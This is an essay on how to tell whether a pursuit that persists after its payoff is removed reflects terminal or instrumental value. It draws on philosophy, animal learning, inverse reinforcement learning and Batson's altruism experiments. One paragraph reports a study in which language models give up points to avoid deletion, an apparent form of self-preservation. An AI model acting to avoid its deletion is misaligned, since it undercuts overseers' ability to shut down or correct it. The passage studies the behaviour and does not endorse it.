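# Why a pursuit that persists after its payoff is removed may still be instrumental

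## Means, ends and the test of removing the payoff

Something has terminal value to an agent if the agent values it for its own sake, and instrumental value if the agent values it for what they expect it to lead to. Philosophers have drawn this distinction since antiquity. Psychologists, economists and computer scientists now use versions of it when they try to infer the goals of a person, an animal or a program from behaviour.

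A series of questions can show the difference between means and ends. A woman who is asked why she exercises may answer that it keeps her healthy. If she is then asked what is good about health, she may name some further good, or she may reply that being healthy is just a good way to be. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Intrinsic vs. Extrinsic Value* (2002) uses exchanges like this one to argue that such explanations must end with something whose goodness does not come from anything else. A pursuit's payoff is the further result for which someone seems to undertake it. On this woman's account, health is the payoff of exercise.

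An observer often has only conduct to go on, because not everyone can answer questions and people can be wrong about their own motives. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2025) gives an example. Alice has an AI assistant that learns her likes and dislikes by watching what she chooses. Given a choice of ice cream or vegetables, she takes the vegetables. She may enjoy them more than sweet food, or she may want to be healthy and believe that vegetables will help, in which case she may even dislike the taste. The assistant should cook vegetables more often if she enjoys them, but look for a healthier ice cream if she would rather have that.

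Watching Alice choose more dinners will not show whether she likes vegetables or just puts up with them for her health. As long as vegetables remain the healthier dish and she believes they are, both explanations predict that she will choose them every time. To tell which is right, someone has to separate the taste of vegetables from their effect on health.

The idea of testing a pursuit by removing its payoff is at least as old as Aristotle's *Nicomachean Ethics*, from the fourth century BC. In Book I, chapter 7, Aristotle says that people choose wealth, flutes and instruments in general for the sake of something else. He says they choose honour, pleasure, reason and the virtues for the sake of happiness but also for themselves, "for if nothing resulted from them we should still choose each of them". In the previous chapter he suggests that the things people pursue even apart from other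 goods, such as intelligence and sight, might be good in themselves.

Aristotle's remark is a counterfactual claim about what people would choose if honour and the rest brought them nothing, and he reports no trial of it. He also supposes that nothing at all results, which removes every payoff at once, something an experimenter usually can't do. Still, his remark contains the whole design of the removal test, which is to take the payoff away, in fact or in imagination, and see whether the pursuit continues. An agent that continues, at some loss to itself, shows persistence.

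In 1903, the English philosopher G. E. Moore proposed a related test, which was to consider which things we would judge good if they existed in complete isolation. Moore was trying to find out what is good, but Alice's assistant needs to know what she wants, which may be different because people can want worthless things for their own sake.

What the observer takes away also has to be a result. Tenen (2022) points out in *How Final and Non-Final Valuing Differ* that to value a thing for the sake of something else is to value it on the condition that it can contribute to that something else. Tenen uses the family heirloom as a counterexample to the inference that whatever a person would stop valuing under changed conditions was only ever a means. People cherish an heirloom on condition that it has a tie to a certain relative, though several philosophers hold that they cherish it partly for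 its own sake. An heir who loses interest in grandmother's ring after discovering that it came from a shop last year has learned something about the ring's past, not lost a payoff.

### Three ways to remove a payoff

An observer can break the link between the pursuit and the payoff, make the payoff unwanted, or supply the payoff whether or not the agent pursues it. Psychologists call the second method devaluation. It leaves the agent's means of getting the payoff unchanged, but it is much easier to make a rat stop wanting food pellets than to make a person stop wanting to be healthy. The table applies each method to Alice, assuming that she has to give up ice cream to eat vegetables.

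| Removal | Alice's case | If vegetables are purely a means to health | If vegetables are purely an end |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cut the link | A blight leaves vegetables tasting the same but no healthier than ice cream | She stops choosing them once she learns of the blight | She continues |
| Devaluation | Alice ceases to care about her health | She stops | She continues |
| Free supply | A daily pill gives her every health benefit of vegetables, whatever she eats | She stops, provided the pill supplies enough | She continues |

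People want some goods, such as Aristotle's example of honour, both as means and as ends. These goods fall between the last two columns, and removing the payoff would probably weaken the pursuit without ending it.

Researchers in animal learning have built two of these removals into a definition of goal-directed action. Balleine and Dezfouli (2019), in *Hierarchical Action Control*, count an action as goal-directed if it responds both to changes in its causal relationship to its consequences and to changes in the value of those consequences. Laboratory procedures, however, tend to combine the removals. *The nucleus accumbens as a nexus between values and goals*, a review of work on goal-directed behaviour, describes the usual ones. To cut the link between action and payoff, an experimenter trains an animal to press a lever for a food pellet and then delivers pellets whether or not the animal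 presses. Pressing becomes less frequent, but the experimenter has also supplied the payoff free. To devalue a food, the experimenter may give the animal a free supply and let it eat until it no longer wants more. If pressing declines after either procedure, the payoff evidently mattered, though it is harder to tell which part of the change caused the decline.

Many animals will work for food even when the same food is freely available, a behavior called contrafreeloading. Standard theories of foraging and learning predict that they would take the free food. *Contrafreeloading and its influencing factors in budgerigars (Melopsittacus undulatus)* lists laboratory rats and pigeons, captive maned wolves, rhesus macaques and grizzly bears among the animals in which researchers have reported the behavior. Delgado, Han and Bain (2021), in *Domestic cats (Felis catus) prefer freely available food*,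 found that cats prefer the food that takes no effort, as the theories predict.

For people, the nearest equivalent is a big lottery prize, which supplies the money that a job would have brought. Survey researchers have long asked workers the "lottery question" of whether they would keep working after such a win. In *Work Centrality and Post-Award Work Behavior of Lottery Winners*, Arvey, Harpaz and Liao studied people in Ohio and Iowa who had actually won. Of the 117 winners in their final sample, 100 (85.5%) had kept working in some form.

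The prizes ranged from $23,000 to $31.8 million, though, and winners of larger prizes were more likely to quit. A free supply of money removes the payoff of work only if it is large enough. Someone who wins $23,000 still needs wages, so one would expect even a person who works purely for money to go back to work. The 85.5% figure is also uncertain. Only 16% of the winners who received the survey replied, and Arvey and colleagues cite an earlier study by H. R. Kaplan in which nearly 80% of million-dollar winners quit. Kaplan also found that quitting was more common among winners of larger prizes, since only about a quarter of those who won $50,000 gave up their jobs.

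### Reward and value

In reinforcement learning, a branch of machine learning, a program learns by trial and error to collect as much of a numerical reward as it can. The field has an exact counterpart to the distinction between ends and means. Reward is what a state is worth in itself, and the value function adds the reward the program can expect afterward.

Suppose a room contains a key and a chest that springs open as soon as an agent picks up the key. Holding the key has a reward of 0, and the open chest has a reward of 10, so the value of holding the key is 0 + 10 = 10. If the lock jammed half the time, the value would be 0 + 5 = 5. In both cases the reward of holding the key is 0, so all of its value is instrumental.

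Suppose a key collector is in the same room and gets a reward of 10 from the key and 0 from the chest. The key's value to the collector is also 10. Both agents cross the room to get the key, and because the chest opens by itself, neither makes a later choice that would reveal whether it was after the key or the chest. Alice's dinner has the same structure, with health in place of the chest.

The three removals all separate the treasure-seeker from the collector, but not all in the same way. If somebody changes the lock, or the seeker loses interest in what the chest contains, the value of the key falls to 0 for the seeker and stays at 10 for the collector. If somebody leaves the chest open from the start, the seeker can still expect 10 with or without the key, so fetching the key has no advantage. The seeker will then stay put if crossing the room takes any effort. If it takes none, the seeker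 may cross anyway and the observer learns nothing from it, so persistence counts as evidence only when it requires some effort or sacrifice.

Observers can easily mistake value for reward when interpreting other people's choices. Marklund and Van Roy (2024), in *Choice Between Partial Trajectories*, describe a chess player who often prefers lines of play that capture the opponent's queen. The player's only goal is to win, and capturing the queen matters only because the player believes it will help. Marklund and colleagues later studied a common method of learning rewards from human choices, which assumes that people choose by reward alone. They proved that if people actually look ahead, and the choices are between single steps, the method recovers the value function instead of the reward. Applied to the treasure-seeker, it would give the key its own reward of 10. Something close to this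 happened in the video game *Montezuma's Revenge*, where the player has to use a ladder to reach a key. A program trained on a learned reward climbed to the top rung and stayed there.

Better questions can clear up the confusion. Marklund and Van Roy prove that, if a person's preferences are consistent in certain ways, a full ranking of partial histories is enough to recover what the person wants, even when the person has false beliefs about how the world works. A full ranking covers histories that would never ordinarily happen, including ones in which the seeker picks up the key and the chest stays shut, so the questions already include cases where the payoff is removed.

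Inverse reinforcement learning tries to infer an agent's rewards from its actions, but the mathematics is discouraging for an observer who can only watch. In *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Amin and Singh (2016) call the true reward "fundamentally unidentifiable" in a single fixed environment. In *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*, Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021) note that the problem remains even if the observer has perfect information about the agent's optimal behaviour.

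Both papers address the problem by changing the conditions. Amin and Singh let the observer rearrange which actions lead to which states, and show that a small number of such experiments recovers the reward as fully as theory permits. Cao and colleagues work with agents whose choices contain a controlled amount of randomness. They recover the reward, up to a constant, from behaviour in sufficiently different environments or under two different rates of discounting the future. For example, if Alice ate vegetables for her health, she would drift towards ice cream as she came to care less about the years ahead, which she would not do if she liked vegetables. More recently, *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) studies how to choose the rearrangements so that the observer needs as few demonstrations as possible.

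Changing locks and leaving chests open are ways of rearranging which actions lead to which states, so these results support the removal test mathematically. But they assume that the agent knows how each new environment works and acts accordingly, which is a strong assumption to make about a rat or about Alice.

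## The argument from persistence to terminal value

Suppose the blight strikes, and Alice goes on choosing vegetables although they are now no healthier than ice cream. Her assistant may conclude that she must want vegetables for themselves. That conclusion needs five premises, and so does the same conclusion from any other removal test:

1. The payoff is gone.
2. The agent knows that it is gone, and believes it.
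3. The agent does not expect it to return.
4. The pursuit serves no other end that the agent has.
5. The agent's conduct reflects what the agent wants now.

Therefore, the agent wants the pursuit for its own sake.

The argument works by elimination. Premise 5 means that Alice chooses vegetables because she wants them, and people want a thing either for itself or for something they expect from it. Premises 1 to 3 imply that she doesn't expect better health from them, and premise 4 implies that she doesn't expect anything else. If all five premises hold, she must want vegetables for themselves.

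Instrumental desires can be eliminated because they depend on beliefs. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Empirical Approaches to Altruism*, someone wants to go to a bar on Main Street because she believes it has the best espresso. If she learns that the bar has closed, she loses that reason for going.

When any of the premises is false, Alice may continue even if she has never wanted vegetables for their own sake.

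| False premise | Why Alice continues |
|---|---|
| The payoff is gone | The blight missed the farm that supplies her, and she knows it |
| She knows and believes that it is gone | She has not heard about the blight |
| She does not expect it to return | She expects healthy vegetables next month and does not want to get used to ice cream |
| Vegetables serve no other end | They are also cheaper |
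| Her conduct reflects what she wants now | She fills her plate as she has for years, without thinking about it |

*Habits in Dual Process Models* (2023) describes research in which habitual popcorn eaters at the cinema ate about as much popcorn when it was stale as when it was fresh, though they said they disliked it stale.

Premise 1 matters mainly because of premise 2, since removing a payoff is the usual way to get an agent to believe it is gone. If Alice wrongly believed that the blight had reached her food and ate vegetables anyway, her choice would be just as informative as if the blight were real. Premise 4 also depends on belief. If Alice thinks that vegetables bring good luck, she has a further end in eating them, even if she is wrong.

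Premise 4 is hard to establish because it covers every other end the agent might have. In-Mind's *Altruism*, a magazine article about experiments on helping, considers how to tell whether a student is really interested in a subject or only wants a good grade. If the interest outlasts the grading, an observer can rule out the grade as the student's ultimate goal. But the student might still want to impress the teacher, or need the subject for a job.

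One overlooked goal can explain several apparent preferences. *Beyond Mimicry* (2025) studied language models playing a game in which a model might have to choose between points now and continuing to play. A deleted model cannot score in later rounds, so a model may give up points to avoid deletion even if it does not value its own existence. The paper acknowledges that pursuing the highest total could explain the entire pattern of choices. If it does, models should avoid deletion most, mild restrictions on their abilities less, and human oversight hardly at all.

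The psychologist Daniel Batson argued by elimination that people sometimes help others for the others' sake. In one of his experiments, students watched what they took to be live video of a woman named Elaine receiving electric shocks, and could offer to take her place. Someone might do that only to end their own distress at watching, so the experimenters told some of the students that they could leave instead. Students who felt strong empathy for Elaine tended to help even when leaving was easy.

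The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy objects that Batson has to assume the students thought leaving would end their distress. If they expected the memory of Elaine to trouble them afterwards, they could still have been helping for their own relief. Leaving was supposed to give them that relief without their having to help her, and the argument fails if it didn't, or if the students doubted that it would.

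### Why the inference comes so easily

People often take a movement to be its own goal when it seems to achieve nothing further. In *Reasoning about 'irrational' actions*, Schachner and Carey (2013) showed 128 American adults an animated character called Tim, who slid left, right and left again, jumping before each slide. For 26 adults, the scene contained coloured balls and boxes, and Tim appeared to be sorting the balls by colour. The other 102 saw him make the same movements in an empty space. Everyone thought he was acting intentionally.

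All 26 people who saw the balls said Tim intended to sort them. Of those who saw the empty space, 50 (49%) said he intended to make the movements themselves, for instance "to jump up and down, and move side to side". Another 33 proposed a goal outside the movements, such as reaching for something overhead or trying to see past an obstacle, though the video showed no such thing. These 33 in effect rejected premise 4.

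Schachner and Carey then showed all the participants one more movement and asked whether they had expected it. Among people who had taken the movements to be the goal, 84% gave answers consistent with the left-right pattern continuing. Among those who had seen the same empty scene but proposed an outside goal, 58% did, which is no better than chance. The first group had evidently formed a view of what Tim was trying to do and used it to predict what he would do next.

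A second experiment tested whether the movement has to look intentional. When a machine pushed a sleeping Tim along the same path, none of 30 people said he intended the movements, compared with 14 of 30 when he moved by himself. The experimenters also asked what Tim was keeping secret, to check whether people were describing the movements only because they had no better answer. Nobody gave the movements as his secret, and most people said they didn't know or that he had none.

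In the third experiment, Tim held a star and jumped towards a box with a star on it. None of the 30 people who saw only this took jumping to be the goal, and 28 said he wanted to put the star in the box. Four other groups saw him jump towards the box and then away again, with up to five sets of jumps, and between 33% and 43% of each group took jumping to be the goal. The share did not rise steadily with the number of jumps, so the inefficiency of his route mattered rather than the amount of jumping. Many people still thought he wanted to reach the box and explained the retreat in other ways, such as hesitation or fright.

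Schachner and Carey compare this reasoning to guessing the rule behind a computer's output. If the computer prints 16 and 64, "powers of two" is a better guess than "even numbers" because it allows fewer numbers but still includes both of these. Likewise, sorting balls by colour requires particular movements, whereas someone whose goal is movement itself could make any movement. It is therefore reasonable for observers to infer an outside goal when one fits, and to infer that the movement itself is the goal when none does. But observers can compare only the goals they have thought of. Tim is also a cartoon with no real intentions, so the experiments can't show how often people who reason this way are right.

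Observers also tend to take premise 5 for granted. In *Plans, Habits, and Theory of Mind* (Gershman, Gerstenberg and colleagues, 2016), 264 people watched an agent take the same route home two or eight times before a shortcut opened on the map. Most predicted that the agent would use the shortcut (94% after two trips and 86% after eight). But people often miss new shortcuts. The paper cites research in which most participants, after nine trips through a virtual maze, overlooked half of the shortcuts that later became available.

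People do know about habits. When they learned that the agent had ignored the shortcut, 57% of those who had watched eight trips explained this with words such as "habit" or "routine". People were also more willing to expect habit in smaller acts. In another experiment, they thought that a man used to turning doorknobs counter-clockwise would probably turn his new office doorknob that way too, despite a warning that it would jam.

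Asking the agent may not help, because people can overestimate how much their inner states drive their behaviour. *Illusory Feelings, Elusive Habits* reports this bias in a study of coffee drinking among 112 American students. According to USC Dornsife's *To break unhealthy habits, stop obsessing over willpower*, participants estimated that tiredness was about twice as important as habit in making them drink coffee, but when their behaviour was tracked for a week, the two were equally strong. The bias persisted when the researchers paid people for accuracy, and when people were explaining somebody else's behaviour.

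A program that learns from human choices can fail disastrously if it treats a means even slightly as an end. Marklund and colleagues prove this for a simple world in which an agent must pass through a step that carries a penalty to reach a large prize, then wait a long time before trying again. Suppose the program's learned reward for the step is a twentieth of the prize's value. If the wait is long enough, the program maximizes its learned reward by staying on the step forever. It then incurs the penalty at every moment and never gets the prize, which is the worst possible result in that world.

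### Three senses of "still instrumental"

A pursuit that outlasts its payoff can still be instrumental by aim, by origin or by policy.

A pursuit is instrumental by aim if the agent engages in it for the sake of an end they have now. This is instrumental value in the ordinary sense, and it is what an observer finds when any of the first four premises fails. The pursuit doesn't have to achieve its end. If Alice hasn't heard about the blight, she still eats her vegetables for her health, even though they don't improve it.

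A pursuit is instrumental by origin if it exists only because it once served an end. The popcorn eaters are an example, assuming they formed the habit when the popcorn was good. Premise 5 fails for them because their eating reflects what used to be worth doing, not what they want now.

A pursuit can begin as a means even when all five premises hold, since a means may become an end. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy defines instrumental desires as those that reasoning about means has "produced or sustained". If Alice started eating vegetables for her health and now simply loves them, reasoning produced her desire but no longer sustains it. Judged by its aim, her desire is terminal. Pointing out that it began with health describes its history correctly but does not refute the argument.

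Finally, a pursuit is instrumental by policy if it belongs to a general way of acting that serves the agent's ends overall, though not on this occasion. In *Rule Rationality*, the economist Robert Aumann (2017) distinguishes choosing the best act in each situation from following the rule that works best across situations of the same kind. His example is the ultimatum game, in which one player proposes how to divide $100 and neither player gets anything if the other rejects the offer.

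Refusing a low offer can be useful in ordinary life because it teaches people to make better ones. The game removes that payoff, since the players are strangers who interact only once, yet responders still usually turn down $20. Aumann attributes this to a rule, "Don't let people kick you in the stomach!", which works through feelings such as pride and insult. *A synthesis of behavioural and mainstream economics* (2019) adds that such rules may work poorly in contrived situations, because evolution shaped them for common ones. Most tests that remove a payoff are contrived, so they are likely places for a useful rule to fail.

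When a responder's policy leads her to refuse automatically, premise 5 fails. If she instead refuses deliberately, because she thinks exceptions would weaken her resolve in future, premise 4 fails and her refusal is instrumental by aim as well. Habits can be policies too. Gershman and colleagues note that acting from habit takes little computation, and that this benefit often outweighs the occasional mistake.

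Aumann's account also leaves open the possibility that an insulted responder wants, at that moment, to see the offer fail and wants nothing further from its failure. All five premises then hold, and she places terminal value on the refusal even though a tendency to feel insulted pays off over a lifetime. It also matters whose ends the policy serves, because a rule that helped her ancestors survive may serve none of her own ends. In that case, the rule is instrumental only in its origin.

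### Two limits on a sound argument

Even when all the premises are true, they show only that Alice wants vegetables for themselves now, not that she did before the blight. She may have eaten them for years purely for her health and come to like them last month. The removal might even have changed what she wants, if she began paying attention to the taste only when she no longer had health to think about. To draw a conclusion about what she wanted before the blight, an observer also needs the premise that her wants stayed the same.

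The argument also shows only that a pursuit has enough terminal value to outweigh the cost of continuing, not how much it has. Batson's team repeated the Elaine experiment with a higher cost, telling students that the shocks they would take in her place were "clearly painful but not harmful". Even students who reported considerable empathy now tended to leave when leaving was easy. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out, they may still have wanted to help Elaine for her own sake, but less than they wanted to avoid the pain.

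## Payoffs that the removal left in place

Batson let some of his students leave because he had guessed that they might help Elaine only to relieve their own distress. But experimenters can remove only the payoffs they have thought of. If the pursuit brings something else the agent wants, the agent may carry on to get that, and premise 4 of the argument fails.

Batson and Shaw (1991), in *Evidence for Altruism*, illustrate the reasoning with two colleagues. Suzie, who loves music, is unusually attentive to Frank, who has plenty of money. Frank wonders whether she likes him or wants him to take her to a concert that weekend. Later that day she finds that her father has sent her two tickets to the concert, and she walks past Frank to invite John. Frank can then infer that she had been attentive because she wanted to go to the concert.

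Batson and Shaw describe two steps for working out a person's ultimate goal. The observer lists the goals that the conduct might serve, then watches what the person does when she can reach one of them without the others. Frank could list the concert as a possible goal because he knew that Suzie loved music, and the tickets let her go without him.

### Free time after the rewards stop

Psychologists who study rewards have relied on a removal test since Edward Deci used it in the early 1970s. Participants work on an activity such as solving puzzles, and the experimenter pays some of them for it. The experimenter then leaves each person alone for a while. They can continue with the puzzles or do something else, and they earn nothing either way. The time they spend on the puzzles is the free-choice measure of intrinsic motivation, which means doing something out of interest or enjoyment. Many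 researchers also ask people how interesting they found the activity.

In 1999 Deci, Richard Koestner and Richard Ryan published a meta-analysis of 128 such experiments. The table gives their main results as differences from a control group, in standard deviations. A figure of −0.40 means that people who had received the reward later spent, on average, 0.4 standard deviations less free time on the activity than the control group.

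| What people received | Effect on free-choice behaviour | Effect on reported interest |
|---|---|---|
| A reward for doing the activity | −0.40 | −0.15 |
| A reward for completing it | −0.36 | −0.17 |
| A reward for doing it well | −0.28 | No reliable effect |
| Positive feedback | +0.33 | +0.31 |

Deci and his colleagues concluded that tangible rewards tend to undermine intrinsic motivation. But rewards reduced free-choice behaviour much more than they reduced reported interest. Questionnaires may be less sensitive than timing, but time spent on the puzzles may also partly reflect something other than interest.

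One payoff that can remain is self-esteem, which is at stake in ego involvement, where people's sense of their own worth depends on doing well. Someone who sees a puzzle as a measure of intelligence, and has just done badly, can use the free period to repair their self-esteem by proving that they can solve it, even though the experimenter has taken away the money.

In three experiments published in 1991, Ryan, Koestner and Deci tested this possibility by comparing ego-involved people with task-involved people, who were concentrating on the activity itself. In the first experiment, participants received positive feedback, and the ego-involved people then spent less of the free period on the activity than the task-involved people did. In the second, the feedback did not confirm their ability, and the ego-involved people persisted more. The third experiment compared positive feedback with no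 feedback. Ego-involved people again persisted less than task-involved people after positive feedback and more without it, but this result was only a tendency.

Positive feedback affected the ego-involved people much as the tickets affected Suzie. It gave them the proof of ability they wanted, so they had less reason to continue. Their self-reports also fit this explanation. In the first two experiments, task-involved people reported the interest, enjoyment and sense of choice that usually accompany intrinsic motivation, and ego-involved people did not. Yet in the second experiment the ego-involved people persisted more, so someone who measured only persistence would have concluded that they cared more about the activity for its own sake.

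Losing a competition can also give people something to prove. In *Competitively Contingent Rewards and Intrinsic Motivation* (Vansteenkiste and Deci, 2003), people competed at puzzles for a $3 prize. The losers were less intrinsically motivated than the winners, but they showed more ego-involved persistence than either the winners or people who had not competed. The experimenters had told some of the losers beforehand that solving three of the four puzzles would put them ahead of 70% of earlier participants. All of these losers met that standard, and they were more intrinsically motivated than losers who had not been given one.

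Other losers received money for meeting the same standard. They spent less free time on the puzzles than losers who were only told they had met it, but reported enjoying them just as much. Results for free time and reported enjoyment also differed in the meta-analysis.

Winning can distort the measure in the opposite direction. Vansteenkiste and Deci describe a 1981 experiment in which some people tried to beat an opponent at puzzles while others, working beside another person, simply did their best. Both groups could see that they had finished faster than the other person. The competitors later spent less free time on the puzzles than the others did, and the researchers concluded that competition itself reduces intrinsic motivation. But the winners had already got what they were competing for, and solving more puzzles could not win it again. Some may have liked the puzzles no less than before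 but had one less reason to do them.

The 1999 meta-analysis's experiments on tangible rewards, about 100 in all, avoid part of this problem. Everyone in their reward groups received a reward, so none of them had to make up for missing one. Some participants could still have felt that their ability was in question. An experimenter can check for this by asking people whether they enjoyed the activity, or by reassuring them about their ability before the free period begins.

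Even if someone does puzzles purely because they enjoy them, the enjoyment may itself be a payoff. Batson and Shaw distinguish the claim that people always act to get pleasure from the claim that people always get pleasure from reaching their goals. The second could be true even if people were aiming at something other than pleasure. The difference matters little for puzzles, since the enjoyment comes from doing them, but it matters far more for helping. A student who takes Elaine's shocks only to enjoy having been kind wants her relief as a means to that enjoyment. A student who wants her to be safe may also be pleased afterwards, without having acted for the pleasure.

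### What Elaine's helpers might have wanted

Batson uses "empathy" for feelings directed at another person in need, such as sympathy, compassion and tenderness. He distinguishes it from personal distress, which includes being alarmed, anxious or upset oneself. His empathy-altruism hypothesis is that empathy gives people a terminal desire for the other person's welfare. There is good evidence that empathy makes people more likely to help. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy cites a preregistered online study of 680 people by McAuliffe and colleagues (2018) that found the link. But people who feel empathy might help for selfish reasons, so the link alone does not show what they want.

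The Elaine experiment was an attempt to find out. The "live" video was a recording, and Elaine was working with the experimenters. She is obviously uncomfortable on the tape, and after her second trial she says a childhood trauma has left her unusually sensitive to shocks.

The experimenters told some students that if they refused to take Elaine's place they could leave, and told others that they would have to watch eight more trials. They also showed each student a questionnaire about values and interests that Elaine had supposedly filled in. For half of the students, her answers closely matched the ones they had given several weeks earlier, which was meant to increase their empathy. The rest saw very different answers.

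If students help only to end their own distress, leaving should do just as well and spare them the shocks. Helping should fall when leaving is easy, however much empathy they feel. If empathy makes them want Elaine to stop suffering, leaving won't achieve that, and those with high empathy should help whether or not leaving is easy. The table shows the percentage of each group that offered to take her place.

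| | Low empathy | High empathy |
|---|---|---|
| Easy to leave | 18% | 91% |
| Hard to leave | 64% | 82% |

Among the low-empathy students, helping fell from 64% to 18% when they were free to go, which shows that leaving could work as a way out. Without that comparison, the 91% might only have meant that nobody saw leaving as much of an alternative. Each group had just 11 students, so the difference between 82% and 91% is one person. Batson's team found the same pattern in further experiments, which used a second person in need and another way of making it easy to leave.

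Some critics doubt that leaving offered a real escape from distress. Even if it did, a student who left might expect to feel guilty or expect other people to think badly of her. Batson and his colleagues therefore tested other payoffs one at a time. By 1991, they and other researchers had run more than 20 experiments on whether selfish motives explain the link between empathy and helping.

Fultz, Batson and colleagues tested the fear of blame in 1986. Students read notes from "Janet Arnold", a lonely first-year student from another state who hoped to find a friend. The researchers told some students to imagine how Janet felt, and others to read objectively and concentrate on how she expressed herself. All the students then had an unexpected chance to volunteer to spend time with her.

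For half of the students, the experimenters made a refusal almost impossible to detect. Each student received the notes in a sealed envelope and believed that nobody else would ever read them. She returned her answer in another sealed envelope to a professor who, as far as she knew, had no idea that Janet was lonely. If she refused, Janet would never learn that anyone had asked. The other students expected both the experimenter and Janet to know if they refused. In both groups, students who had imagined Janet's feelings offered more help than those who had read the notes objectively, so fear of blame does not explain why empathy increased helping.

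Sealed envelopes don't prevent guilt, because the student still knows that she refused. Batson's team reasoned that people feel less guilty when they have a good excuse, and in 1988 they reported three studies that gave people one. In one study, students deciding whether to help a young woman saw how seven earlier students had responded. Some saw that five of the seven had agreed to help, and others saw that only two had. Among students with low empathy, fewer helped when most of the earlier students had refused. Students with high empathy helped at a high rate in both cases.

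In another study, students could divide their effort between two tasks. Correct answers on one earned them tickets in a raffle for $30, and correct answers on the other reduced the number of shocks another person would receive. The experimenters gave some students an excuse for choosing the raffle task by telling them that one task used letters and the other numbers, and that most people preferred the kind used in the raffle task. High-empathy students still helped when they had this excuse.

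The third excuse was a qualifying test. Students could volunteer to take another person's shocks, but they had to pass the test first. The experimenters told some of them that most students passed, and others that most failed. Somebody who wanted only a clear conscience could volunteer for the hard test, make little effort and fail without blame. When students believed the test was hard to pass, those with low empathy performed worse and those with high empathy performed better, as one would expect if the high-empathy students really wanted to qualify.

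The qualifying test is the strongest of the three studies because it measures effort as well as willingness to volunteer. But all three depend on an excuse relieving guilt, and Batson and Shaw admit that no excuse would relieve the guilt of someone who felt it automatically whenever they failed to help. They think few people, if any, are like that.

### Pride, shared joy and a better mood

A helper may also hope to feel proud of helping. To test this, Batson's team told students that they would be able to spare another person some electric shocks, at no cost or risk to themselves. Half of them later learned that they would not get to help. In some cases the threat to the other person had also disappeared by luck. Students who wanted to feel proud should have been disappointed to lose their chance, even when the other person was now safe. But the moods of high-empathy students improved when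 the person escaped the shocks, whether or not they had helped.

Another study looked for signs of what students were thinking about while they decided whether to help. The students heard about a young woman who had lost her parents in a car crash and was struggling to keep her younger brother and sister. They then named the ink colour of various words, which takes longer when a word relates to something a person is thinking about. Among high-empathy students, those who helped were slower on words about her situation, such as "loss" and "adopt". Helping was not associated with slower responses to "proud" and "praise", or to "guilt" and "shame".

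Neither study directly tested why people help. A student could be glad that a stranger was safe and still have hoped for some praise. Slow colour-naming shows only that a word was on her mind. The results are evidence against pride as the main motive, but weaker evidence than helping rates would be.

Concern for someone is hard to separate from the hope of sharing her happiness when things improve, because the helper can have that pleasure only if the other person is better off. In 1989, Smith, Keating and Stotland proposed that this hope explains why people with empathy help. They tested the idea by telling some participants that they would never find out whether their help had worked. Contrary to the proposal, people with high empathy helped more than those with low empathy even when they expected no news. But a check on the experimental conditions had failed, so the researchers regrouped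 the participants by how much more empathy than distress they reported. After the regrouping, those with more empathy no longer helped more when they expected no news.

Batson and Shaw doubt the second analysis but have little confidence in the first. In a different test by Batson's team, people heard an interview with a woman in need, then chose whether to hear from her again or from someone else. The experimenters told them she had a 20%, 50% or 80% chance of being much better by the next interview. If people with high empathy had been looking forward to sharing her relief, more of them should have chosen her as the odds improved. People with high empathy did choose her more often than people with low empathy, but the odds made no clear difference. Nobody in these studies could help, so the results are better evidence about what empathic people want to hear than about why they help.

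Robert Cialdini and his colleagues suggested that empathy makes people sad and that they help in order to cheer themselves up. An experimenter can remove this payoff by promising people something else that will improve their mood whether they help or not. In two studies published in 1989, Batson's team found that people with high empathy still helped after such a promise. Schaller and Cialdini had reported the opposite from a similar experiment the year before, though they acknowledged that their evidence was weak. Batson and Shaw thought Cialdini's explanation was probably wrong but acknowledged that they might be the ones who were mistaken.

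### How complete is the list of rivals?

Testing payoffs one at a time can miss an instrumental motive when either of two payoffs would be enough to sustain the behavior. For example, a student who doesn't care about Janet might help her either to avoid blame or to avoid guilt. She would still help in secret, because refusing would make her feel guilty, and she would still help if a private excuse removed the guilt, because others would be watching.

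Batson replied in a 2011 book, quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, that no known selfish explanation or combination of them fits the evidence. The colour-naming study gives him some support, since it tested for thoughts of reward and punishment together and found neither. An experiment that removed distress, blame, guilt and the hope of a better mood at once would be more convincing.

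The philosopher Elliott Sober and the biologist David Sloan Wilson thought that experiments of this kind could not settle the question. In *Unto Others* (1998), they accepted that Batson had refuted some selfish explanations, but argued that a defender of universal selfishness can always propose another selfish goal. They preferred an evolutionary argument that parents who care directly about their children should look after them more reliably than parents who care only about their own feelings, because the latter will help only if a child's trouble makes them feel bad enough. The philosopher Stephen Stich has disputed this argument.

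Batson claims less than Sober and Wilson's objection suggests. He accepts the empathy-altruism hypothesis provisionally, until someone produces new evidence or a plausible selfish explanation of the existing results. It is fair to expect critics to name a specific payoff and explain why it would produce the pattern he found.

The Stanford Encyclopedia, whose entry draws on work by Stich, John Doris and colleagues, names avoiding divine punishment as one such payoff. Sealed envelopes cannot hide a decision from an omniscient God, and many people believe that God punishes those who refuse to help. But students who felt little empathy for Janet presumably believed in God about as often as the others, so the explanation also requires believers to think that God is more likely to punish a refusal when they feel empathy. Researchers could test the idea by comparing believers with non-believers.

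Other rival explanations don't involve selfish motives. A student may help Janet to live up to a principle, such as fairness, and want Janet's welfare only as a means to that end. Batson calls this "principlism", and wrote in 2011 that there was no clear evidence for or against it. According to the encyclopedia, people may also have an ultimate desire to follow any of the countless norms of their culture, and Batson designed none of his experiments to rule this out. Some helping might also be habitual.

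Explaining the helping by norms runs into the same difficulty as explaining it by divine punishment. Elaine's low-empathy observers had presumably grown up with much the same rules about helping, yet only 18% of them helped when they could leave. To explain why 91% of the high-empathy observers helped, a norm would have to apply especially to people one feels for. Such norms may well exist, since people often think they owe more to those they are close to.

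In 1997, Cialdini and colleagues suggested that empathic helpers feel at one with the person in need, which would make it hard to distinguish helping her from helping oneself. They asked participants to choose a pair of overlapping circles to represent the relationship, and to say how far they would use the word "we" for it. According to the encyclopedia, neither answer shows that people believe they are literally the same person as someone else. A woman of 30 who saves for her old age is looking after herself, because she and the 70-year-old who will spend the money are one person. Feeling close to Elaine is different, because she and the helper are two people. Batson's team also found problems with the methods of the 1997 studies, and when they corrected these, empathy was again linked to helping.

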